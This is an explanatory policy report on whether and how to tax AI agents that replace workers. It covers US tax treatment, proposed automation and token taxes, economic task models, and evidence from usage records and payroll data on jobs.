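# Where to Draw the Line Between a Worker's Tool and Automated Labor

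## How the tax system treats workers, machines and software

Automated labor is work that machines or software do and that people did before, or would otherwise do. This includes factory robots, but the proposals of 2026 mostly concern AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. An agent might read incoming invoices, match them to purchase orders, query a supplier about a discrepancy and schedule the payment. If a firm gives that agent to an accounts clerk, who then processes more invoices in a day, economists call this augmentation, because the worker still does the job but is more productive. Using the agent instead of the clerk is substitution, which means producing the same output with less human labor.

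Some politicians, academics and AI companies now want the law to treat technology that replaces workers differently from technology that helps them, usually by taxing the replacement. They need a rule that separates the two. Current tax law has no such rule, because the tax due on a payment depends mainly on who receives the money.

A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, profits or sales. A payroll tax is a tax on wages that employer and employee both pay, and it usually funds social insurance. In the United States the rate is 15.3%, split evenly between the two, with 12.4 percentage points going to Social Security (pensions and disability benefits) and 2.9 to Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people). Workers also pay income tax. A company pays federal corporate income tax at 21% on its profit, which is its revenue minus deductions, the costs that the law lets it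 subtract.

### A clerk and a subscription

Suppose a firm employs a clerk at $60,000 a year, then dismisses the clerk and pays $25,000 a year for an agent that does the same work. (The prices are illustrative.)

A firm deducts a clerk's salary, its own half of the payroll tax, and a software subscription from its revenue. (Machines and other assets that a firm buys and keeps for years come under separate depreciation rules.) Each deducted dollar cuts the firm's corporate tax by 21 cents, so the deduction by itself favors neither the clerk nor the software. The difference in tax treatment is in how the recipients are taxed.

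| Federal tax, per year | With the clerk | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm, all deductible | $64,590 | $25,000 |
| Payroll tax, both halves | $9,180 | none |
| Income tax paid by whoever receives the money | about $5,000 from the clerk | $0 to $5,250 from the vendor |
| Corporate tax on the firm's $39,590 saving | none | $0 to $8,314 |
| Total | about $14,200 | $0 to $13,564 |

The income tax figure assumes an unmarried clerk with no children and no other income who takes the standard deduction. The clerk owes payroll tax from the first dollar of pay and cannot deduct rent or groceries. The vendor owes tax only on what is left after paying for computers, electricity and staff. It would owe $5,250, the top of its range, only if it had no costs. If it keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, it owes $1,050 on this subscription.

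An AI vendor that runs at a loss owes no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that this is the case for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

That leaves the firm's own saving. Extra profit of $39,590 would bring in $8,314 at the full 21%, but large companies often pay much less than the full rate. Ramzanali cites estimates by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank, of 7.9% for Alphabet and 1.4% for Amazon. At Amazon's rate the saving would yield about $550. With a firm that pays the full rate and a vendor on a 20% margin, the government collects roughly $9,400 where it used to collect $14,200. (It gets a little more back than that, since some of the vendor's costs are other people's wages.)

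All of this assumes that the clerk stays out of work. If the clerk finds another job at the same pay, the $14,200 comes back and the government collects more than before. The two variables in a model of federal revenue from RAND, an American policy institute, are re-employment and how vendors price AI. A vendor with a monopoly could charge just under $64,590, and nearly all of what the firm used to spend on the clerk would become the vendor's profit. If vendors compete until they sell at cost, they have no profit to tax. The firm's saving may not last either, because its rivals can buy the same agent and cut their prices.

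Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, found that revenue falls whether AI is sold at monopoly prices or at cost. Corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor under monopoly pricing, and falling prices could shrink corporate receipts further if AI is sold at cost. The clerk's $14,200 is only slightly more than 21% of $64,590 because a $60,000 clerk pays little income tax. Higher earners face federal income tax rates of up to 37%, and Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, expects lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals to be hit hardest, with AI displacing 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years.

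The example also relates to tax neutrality, the principle that tax should not affect a firm's choice between two ways of doing the same work. If the clerk and the agent both cost $60,000 before tax, the firm would pay $64,590 for the clerk and $60,000 for the agent. The firm would therefore save money by choosing the agent even if it were no better than the clerk and cost up to $4,589 more before tax.

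MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives economy-wide estimates of the effective tax, 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment. The estimates come from a 2020 paper by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who concluded that firms automate tasks in which machines have little or no advantage over people. The 25.5% includes employers' contributions to pensions and health insurance, which many people would not call a tax, and the 5% covers software and equipment that a firm buys outright, so neither number applies exactly to a subscription. The gap is wide enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

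Nearly everyone in the debate claims to favor neutrality, but they mean different things by it. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* identified it as the common theme among experts of quite different politics. ITEP's analysts want neutrality between machines and workers, with changes to depreciation that would put AI and automation on a roughly even footing with labor. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes, wants the same write-off for every kind of business investment, and so opposes bills that would take a tax break away from data centers alone.

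### The revenue at stake

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, projected the following federal revenue for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. The figures are from its February report, *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Source | Projected revenue, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | $2,751 billion |
| Payroll taxes | $1,826 billion |
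| Corporate income taxes | $404 billion |
| All revenue, including customs duties and other sources | $5,596 billion |

Payroll taxes were expected to bring in four and a half times as much as corporate taxes. If payroll tax revenue fell by a tenth, corporate tax revenue would have to rise by about 45% to make up the loss, not counting the lost income tax.

The corporate figure has proved too high. Corporate receipts fell 24%, to about $280 billion, in the first nine months of the fiscal year, according to Thomson Reuters' *CBO estimates FY 2026 budget deficit hits $1.4 trillion* (2026). Profits were rising at the time. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, attributes much of the fall to spending on chips and data centers, which qualifies for investment write-offs that Congress enacted in 2025. So, at least for now, receipts from the tax that is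 supposed to apply to AI's profits are falling during the AI boom. Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises* (2026) puts total receipts at $5.40 trillion, about $200 billion under the projection, but tariff refunds after a Supreme Court ruling explain that gap better than anything to do with AI.

Estimates of the share of federal revenue that depends on labor are two-thirds (Wenger), about three-quarters (Ramzanali) and 84% (Price and Suresh). The 84% figure counts all individual income and payroll taxes, including income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of many small businesses. The lower estimates are therefore closer to the revenue that would be at risk if automation replaced workers on a large scale. Other rich countries have a similar exposure. In Canada, for example, individual income tax supplies about 46% of tax revenue.

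None of these figures is a forecast that the revenue will disappear. In a 2024 report, the CBO left open the possibility that AI would create enough new tasks and jobs to offset the loss. The economist Spencer Bastani noted in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that augmentation even adds to revenue, because a tool that raises a worker's productivity and pay also raises the tax on that pay.

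### Who wants a tax on automated labor

The idea is older than AI agents (Bill Gates proposed a robot tax in 2017), but in 2026 it acquired a surprising supporter. On April 6 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It argued that AI may expand corporate profits and capital gains while reducing reliance on wages and payroll taxes, and that this could erode the tax base for Social Security, Medicaid, food aid and housing assistance; InvestmentNews' *OpenAI calls for taxing AI use to shore up fraying safety nets* has the passage. (Only Social Security on that list has a payroll tax of its own. The others depend on general revenue, so their exposure is through income tax.)

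OpenAI's remedy, which Fortune (2026) quoted in full, was to rely more on taxes on capital. The company named higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate income, or sustained returns from AI, and suggested exploring "taxes related to automated labor". The quoted sentence gives no rate or base for such a tax, and no test for what counts as automated labor. OpenAI's website describes *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "early and exploratory", and the company invited others to refine or challenge the ideas. It had received more than 400 responses by June.

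A second article in Fortune (2026) reported that some readers doubted OpenAI's motives. It is at least reasonable to look at who would pay. A company without profits would pay nothing more under a higher profits tax, though OpenAI's investors would pay more under a higher capital gains tax. A tax on automated labor might fall on OpenAI's customers or on OpenAI itself, depending on how legislators wrote it.

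Politicians have been more specific about the taxes they want than about what counts as automated labor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, both proposed a tax on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process and vendors usually bill by. *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Congress still had no AI tax bill before it in May. By the end of September it had several. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a token tax with a rate tied to unemployment, which its sponsors present as protection against mass job loss (Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona followed with taxes on the AI and digital advertising businesses of the largest technology companies, to pay for worker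 programs and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026).

Both bills are a response to job losses, but neither would tax the loss of a particular job. Kelly's tax would apply even to a technology company whose AI had never displaced anyone. Representative Sara Jacobs, a co-sponsor of Casar's bill, said it would tax "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts", so it might also tax uses that don't.

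Opponents question whether such taxes are needed, as well as how they would work. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, does not expect AI to displace workers faster than the economy can handle. He argues that governments can keep taxing income and consumption as they do now. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation says that so far AI has made employees more productive rather than replacing them.

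### Who would pay

Ramzanali's list, published in October 2026 by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, sorts 34 possible taxes into six families and names the payers for each. The last column below applies the list to the clerk.

| Family | Options | Examples | Who pays | In the clerk's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center taxes | 10 | Electricity tax, property tax, water fee | Data center operators, owners and investors; cloud providers | The company whose servers run the agent |
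| Chip taxes | 2 | Computer equipment tax, chip tariff or export fee | Data center operators; chip importers and exporters | Whoever imported or installed the chips |
| Data taxes | 3 | Data tax, data broker tax | AI model makers, platforms and data brokers | The maker of the model inside the agent |
| AI company and product taxes | 10 | AI revenue tax, token tax, digital services tax | AI companies and enterprise users | The vendor, or the firm as its customer |
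| Automation taxes | 4 | Robot tax, layoff tax, displaced worker surcharge | Employers | The firm that dismissed the clerk |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Value-added tax, higher corporate tax, wealth tax | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs | Shareholders of the firm and the vendor, along with many people who have no link to either |

Only the automation taxes, four of the 34 options, apply to a firm because of what it did as an employer. An electricity tax is the same per kilowatt-hour whether the agent helps a clerk or replaces one. This makes it simpler, because no one has to distinguish between the two, but it also means that augmentation is taxed.

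The company that pays a tax may not bear its cost. A vendor can raise its subscription price to cover a token tax, and the firm that subscribes can pass the increase on to its own customers. Bray raises this objection to any excise tax on AI, and it applies to some degree to every row of the table.

### What a legal line would be for

A line between a tool and automated labor has uses beyond taxation. Lawmakers might also want to make firms report when an agent takes over work that people did, or to limit or forbid the use of agents for certain work. A definition that is good enough for one of these purposes can fail badly for another.

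The tax office has to decide how much a firm owes as well as whether it owes anything. If the agent took over 70% of the clerk's tasks and a colleague absorbed the rest, the firm might owe tax for a whole clerk or for seven-tenths of one. The firm also has a reason to contest the decision. If the tax simply replaced the lost $9,180, the firm would save money by spending any smaller amount each year on rearranging job titles and contracts so that the rule no longer applied. Mistakes are fairly easy to fix, though, because the government can refund a tax or collect it late.

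A disclosure rule can use a vaguer definition than a tax can, because firms owe nothing based on what they report. But a firm that fears bad publicity will describe the clerk's departure as a reorganization, while one that wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway. If officials later used the reports to assess a tax, firms would have another reason to distort them.

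On the day a firm switches an agent on, it must be able to tell whether it is breaking the law, so a prohibition cannot depend on how many people the firm employs a year later. A limit on particular acts is easier to follow. For example, the law could let the agent prepare a payment but require a person to approve it. Even a clear rule of this kind may not save a clerk's job, because one person can approve the work of many agents.

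All three uses require deciding what fact about an agent or a firm should trigger the rule. It could be a fact about the agent, such as how many steps it takes without a person, how many tokens it consumes, or what it costs. It could also be a fact about the firm, such as a dismissal, or a payroll that shrinks while sales grow. Holtz-Eakin raised this difficulty for a robot tax by asking, "What counts as one robot?" Better counting would not resolve the clerk's case, because the firm's payroll records show the dismissal and its accounts show the subscription, but neither shows whether one caused the other.

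## Why the same AI agent can assist one worker and replace another

It is hard to say whether an agent caused a clerk's dismissal, partly because agents rarely take over a whole job. An accounts clerk enters invoices, chases suppliers, reconciles bank statements and answers auditors' questions, and an agent may do some of these tasks well and others badly. Most economists who study automation therefore start with the tasks and work out the effect on jobs from there.

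### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents the standard model, in which either people or machines do each task. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which affects demand for labor in several ways.

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor at the task a machine takes over. If an agent enters a firm's invoices, the firm stops paying people to enter them. The productivity effect raises demand for labor at the tasks people still do, because the automated task costs less and the firm can cut its prices and sell more. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as investigating payments an agent has flagged. These tasks always raise the demand for labor, but a firm can automate without creating any.

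The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. An agent that costs $1,000 less than a clerk takes over the same tasks as one that costs $50,000 less, but it leaves the firm almost no savings to pass on to its customers. The same is true when a firm switches only to avoid payroll tax.

### Why demand matters

Suppose an agent halves the human hours an insurance claim takes, and the price of handling a claim also halves. Total hours then depend on how many more claims come in at the lower price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies the number of claims by 2^e. Each claim takes half the human hours, so total hours are multiplied by 0.5 × 2^e.

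| Elasticity of demand | Claims handled | Total hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Double | No change |
| 2 | Quadruple | Double |

The agent is identical in all three rows. It does the same steps in each claim and saves the same number of hours.

The formula is a special case of one that *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses to explain the rise and fall of manufacturing jobs. Labor equals demand at the current price divided by output per hour (L = D(p)/A), and the price equals the wage divided by output per hour (p = w/A). When output per hour rises, employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

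This result assumes that labor is the only cost, so the agent is free, that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, and that wages, customers' incomes and the quality of the service stay the same. If the agent instead costs a fifth of the old price, the new price is 70% of the old one rather than 50%. Hours then fall by 29% even at an elasticity of 1, and the elasticity has to reach about 1.9 before they stop falling. If the firm has no competitors and keeps its old price, hours halve whatever the elasticity is.

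Claims handling is probably near the top of the table, because making claims cheaper to process doesn't cause more car crashes, although it might bring in small claims that people didn't bother to file before. But elasticity can change greatly over time. Bessen reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Production jobs in broadwoven textiles fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

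*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) has a similar result from a simulated labor market in which AI workers compete with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, by 0.7 points when it is 4, and by 0.3 points when it is 8, although AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case. The exact figures depend on how the simulation works, and its threshold is clearly higher than Bessen's. Even so, the share of work that AI does was a poor guide to the number of people who lost their jobs.

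### Tasks, jobs, firms, occupations and the economy

Whether an AI agent assists a worker or replaces one also depends on whether we consider a single task or the whole job. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes a field experiment in which AI voice agents interviewed job applicants in place of recruiters. The agents completely replaced recruiters in that task. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and made the hiring decisions, so the agents were closer to a tool in the recruiter's job as a whole.

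Bank tellers are the best-known example of how automation can replace workers in each workplace without shrinking the occupation. Automated teller machines (ATMs) dispensed cash, so each branch needed fewer tellers. Branches also became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, according to Schickling (2026), Vanguard's chief economist. Between 1985 and 2002 the number of ATMs in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000, according to figures reproduced by econlife (2015). An official in 1990 would therefore have seen substitution in a branch but not in the national figures. Total employment grew by more than a quarter between 1985 and 2002, however, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that the number of tellers has fallen by nearly 30% since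 2010 and attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation.

Employment at one firm can change differently from employment across the economy. If a firm uses agents to cut its prices and wins customers from its rivals, it may hire people while the rivals dismiss a larger number. A firm may also hire fewer people without an equal fall in total employment, because the people it no longer hires may find work elsewhere. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, give both reasons for not reading their firm-level results as economy-wide ones.

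For the economy as a whole, new kinds of work matter most, and they are slow to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) estimates that about six in ten Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that were not yet in use in 1940. It also reports that, after the first mass-market personal computers appeared in 1977, job titles added in the 1980s made up 3.8% of labor input in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000. That suggests a lag of two decades, but in a count based on a different catalog of job titles, new work fell from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

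### Senior and junior workers

One agent can also have opposite effects on two people in the same office. Suppose a senior lawyer asks an agent for a research memo that a junior lawyer would otherwise have written. The senior lawyer checks the memo, advises the client and has time to take on another. The agent augments the senior lawyer's work by substituting for the junior lawyer.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, have a theory of who gains when machines take over some of an occupation's tasks. They assume that the tasks need different amounts of training and that a worker must be able to do all those that remain. If machines take over the easier tasks, the remaining job is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages rise and employment falls. If machines take over the harder tasks, more people can do what is left, so wages fall and employment rises.

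Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed the most training, such as checking stock records and computing prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
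|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Knowing that an agent does routine work is therefore not enough to predict whether it will assist or replace a worker, because routine tasks can be the easy part of one job and the hard part of another. The results in the table are also hard to fit into any legal definition. The accounting clerks who kept their jobs did more valuable work for 39% more pay, which sounds like augmentation, but the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million, which sounds like substitution.

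Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, but their explanation depends on strong assumptions. They assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, and they acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms needed only so much bookkeeping. They also assume that the remaining tasks stay together in one job. A law firm could instead split the junior lawyer's job, giving the research to an agent, the court filings to a paralegal and the client calls to a partner.

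### Autonomy as the dividing line

Many people would draw the line at autonomy, treating software that acts alone as a replacement and software that waits for a person as a tool. Some good evidence supports this. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) measured US companies' exposure to agentic AI by how closely their share prices followed growth in its use. They defined agentic use as AI responses that end by calling another program to do something. In the six months after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, in September 2025, companies one standard deviation more exposed to agentic AI had 4.73% lower growth in job postings, with the decline among non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict any significant change after controlling for agentic use.

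This evidence reflects what investors expect and what firms advertise. It doesn't show which companies used agents or how they used them. It also doesn't show whether less autonomous software is harmless, and in some cases that software clearly causes harm.

Between 2023 and mid-2025, GitHub Copilot mainly answered questions in a chat window and suggested code as a programmer typed, and the programmer decided what to keep. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinational firms that already had contracts with GitHub. Firms tended to adopt Copilot when their contracts came up for review, and the review dates had been set before Copilot existed, so the timing was unrelated to hiring plans. Among firms that adopted because of a review, technical hiring fell by 29% after a year, from roughly 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced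 ones did not change.

Copilot, a simple tool, is better described as cutting hiring than as cutting employment, because it didn't lead to more departures and total technical headcount was unchanged after a year. The drop in hiring still matters for taxation, because a tax on dismissals would have raised nothing from these firms.

Google Translate, an even simpler tool, has affected employment itself. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States and found fewer translators where people used it more. Their estimate, as published by Convoco, is that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023.

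Fully autonomous systems can have the opposite effect, though the evidence is thinner. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, AI agents conducted job interviews alone, and the applicants they interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them also started work and stayed. Employment rose among those applicants, but if the firm had a fixed number of vacancies, some of their jobs may have come at the expense of applicants interviewed by people.

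In medical screening, AI systems can now check a photograph of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician looking at it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which every patient offered the AI exam at a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral to an eye specialist. Among patients with abnormal AI results, 64% saw a specialist. At those rates, specialists would see more patients with AI screening than with ordinary referrals only if the AI found a problem in more than about a third of the patients it examined.

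A study in Rwanda is a cleaner comparison because both groups went to a specialist only after a screening result. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that immediate AI-supported results raised attendance to 51.5%, from 39.6% with slower grading by people. If the number of referrals was the same, that is 30% more specialist visits. The AI took over grading the photographs from people and created work for the clinic that treated the patients, but neither study counted jobs.

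*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) tracked employment at 21,559 American firms. The heaviest spenders on AI increased employment by about 10% after adopting it, and entry-level employment by 12%, while light spenders had no significant change. Heavy spending is associated with coding agents and direct access to models rather than chat subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *Data From 21,000 Firms Reveals*. If autonomy were the line between assisting workers and replacing them, employment at the heaviest spenders should have fallen instead. But firms that expect to grow may also spend more on AI, and the study's comparison of early and later adopters only partly accounts for that.

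The most basic problem with autonomy as a test is that it depends on how a firm uses the software. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls a step augmented if a person checks the AI's output and automated if nobody does. In its example, a data scientist asks an AI to draft a report, and the AI may also fetch the data and run the analysis. If the data scientist checks only the finished report, the drafting is augmented and the two earlier steps are automated. If the data scientist also checks the analysis, that step becomes augmented, although the software has not changed.

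A firm could avoid a tax on autonomous agents by having someone click "approve". It could also cross the line from assistance to automation without buying anything new, because it makes sense to check AI's work less often as it becomes more reliable. A subscription that assisted workers in March may be doing unsupervised work by September.

An AI agent's autonomy may be a better guide to who benefits from it than to whether it eliminates jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) presents a model in which less knowledgeable workers handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to experts. In this model, autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. On this view, a tax on only autonomous agents would protect junior lawyers but leave senior ones somewhat worse off.

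### What a tax office could see at the time of purchase

Suppose the tax has to be settled when the firm buys the agent. The table compares what the tax office could know then with what it could find out later.

| What affects the outcome | On the day of purchase | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's price | On the invoice | On the invoice |
| Whether the agent can act without approval | In the product's documentation, roughly | In usage logs, if the firm keeps them |
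| Whether anyone checks its work | Unknown | Only by inspecting the firm |
| Which tasks it takes over, and how much training they need | The firm's own description | Job descriptions, which the firm writes |
| Whether the firm cuts prices and sells more | Unknown | In its accounts, mixed with every other cause |
| People the firm would otherwise have hired | Unknown | Only by comparison with similar firms |
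| Jobs at rival firms, and new occupations | Unknown | In national statistics, years or decades later |

The tax office would also have the firm's payroll tax returns. In the United States, the quarterly federal return gives the number of employees and their total wages but not their occupations, so the office could not tell from it whether a firm had replaced junior lawyers with senior ones or had given everyone a raise and let a few people go.

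A tax office could therefore reliably check only the price and the product's features on the day of purchase. Both would be the same in every row of the insurance example, so a tax based on them would charge the same amount per agent whether hours of human work fell by 29% or doubled.

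## What usage records, payroll data and layoff reports show

A tax office that cannot classify an AI agent on the day a firm buys it could wait and judge by results. It could use AI vendors' records of how people use their products, payroll data, and employers' stated reasons for cutting jobs. Researchers already use these sources to study the labor market as a whole, but the tax office would have to use them to decide what one firm owes.

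### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The best-known usage records are in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For the January and March 2026 editions, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. Claude itself reads the transcripts and assigns each one to a pattern of use, and Anthropic groups the five patterns into automation and augmentation. (The accounting examples below are illustrative.)

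| Pattern | Group | What the user does | In an accounts office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with minimal back-and-forth | "Match these invoices to these orders" |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Asks for a payment reminder, then for a politer one |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works through the task with Claude | Builds a cash forecast, changing the assumptions at each step |
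| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks how to record a prepaid lease |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for comments on their own work | Asks Claude to look for errors in a reconciliation |

On Claude.ai the two groups are close in size, and the lead has changed hands twice.

| Claude.ai conversations | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
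| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | 44% | 53% |

The February figures come from a summary, businessdatasolutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The few conversations missing from each row fit neither group.

Automation is much more common in the API, where it made up 77% of use in the September 2025 edition and about three-quarters in November. Anthropic (2026) reports that it "decreased sharply" in February 2026 but gives no percentage in the main text. Augmentation in the API rose only slightly over the same three months, so a larger share of records must have fitted neither group.

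This doesn't mean that businesses began to automate less. More of the API traffic now comes from Claude Code, which splits a programming job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. Its API sample consists of unlinked pairs of requests and replies, so the classifier cannot detect whether a person later corrected the result. The measured rate of automation can therefore change when the software divides its work differently.

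The newest edition, from June 2026, has no overall split in its main text, but it shows how much the product matters. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The requests are similar. A tax on automated use would treat a writer using chat and one using Claude Code differently, although each ends up with a blog post.

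### Why the pattern of use does not reveal the effect on jobs

The labels "automation" and "augmentation" describe how the person typing works with Claude, but the person whose job is at risk may be someone else. Suppose an accounts clerk tells Claude to match a batch of invoices and spends the time saved chasing late payers. That conversation counts as automation, though the clerk still has a job. If the clerk's manager instead spends an hour working with Claude on the monthly accounts, which the clerk used to prepare, that conversation counts as augmentation, even if the manager then decides that the firm no longer needs a clerk.

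The label also doesn't measure how much judgment the user hands over. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. The request is highly automated because the user just wants the result, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make. The evidence on Google Translate suggests that simple requests like this can still take work away from translators.

In February 2026, 45% of conversations on Claude.ai were for work, 42% were personal and 12% were coursework. A usage-based tax would first have to separate these, and the vendor can often tell them apart only by what the user writes.

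People who had used Claude for at least six months gave it directive requests in 29% of conversations, compared with 38% for newer users. If a tax office treated a high automation share as a sign of displacement, a firm's tax bill might fall as its staff gained experience with AI, even if it was hiring fewer people.

For the June edition, Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and chances of finding new work. This is some evidence against equating automated use with harm to the user. But the survey reached active Claude users, who probably include few people who had lost their jobs to it, and enthusiasts may delegate more. Only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third put a junior colleague's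 chance of losing theirs above 60%.

A rule based on usage records would also be easy to avoid. A firm could program its software to add a question after each task, so that a directive request looked like iteration. It could also switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so that no vendor would have records of its use. A tax office would also need the records of a named firm, but Anthropic publishes its data only in aggregate to protect users' privacy.

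### What payroll data show about young workers

Payroll data record jobs directly. In the most influential study of them, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records of millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll provider. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do, then tracked employment in each group by age.

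Between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9%.

Many things besides AI could have caused this, including higher interest rates and a correction after technology firms overhired during the pandemic. The authors therefore compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a firm cuts back because it lost a large customer, employment should fall about equally in its exposed and unexposed occupations, so a gap between them needs another explanation. On this comparison, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. A November 2025 revision put the fall at 16%. The result held when the authors excluded technology firms, and when they excluded occupations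 that people can do remotely.

They then used the Anthropic Economic Index to divide occupations by how people used Claude for their tasks. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the most automated use, and they found no similar fall where use was mostly augmentation. This is the best evidence that the distinction in the usage records matters for jobs. But it applies to whole occupations, and the payroll data don't show which employers used AI. The Index data begin in January 2025, two years after employment started to decline, so they don't show how people were using AI at that point. Offshoring could also explain some of the pattern, since tasks that are easy to hand to Claude in one instruction may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad.

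Other studies find little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Unlike the Stanford team, they knew who used AI chatbots. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release.

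A 2026 paper by the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory has results that fit both sides. They measured exposure by the tasks people already do with Claude and found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, as TechInformed reported. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in those occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, according to People Matters. Massenkoff and McCrory call this evidence tentative and note that young people may have chosen other careers or gone back to school. (Anthropic sells the product in question, which is a reason for caution about its reassuring results, although the fall in hiring is hardly one of them.)

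These findings conflict less than they seem to. Someone who cannot find a first job and returns to university doesn't count as unemployed, and a study of employed people misses anyone who never got a job. The group of young workers in the most exposed occupations is also small. If people aged 22 to 25 are about a twelfth of the workforce and a fifth of them are in that group, a 16% fall in the group's employment removes less than 0.3% of all jobs, which could easily go unnoticed in national statistics.

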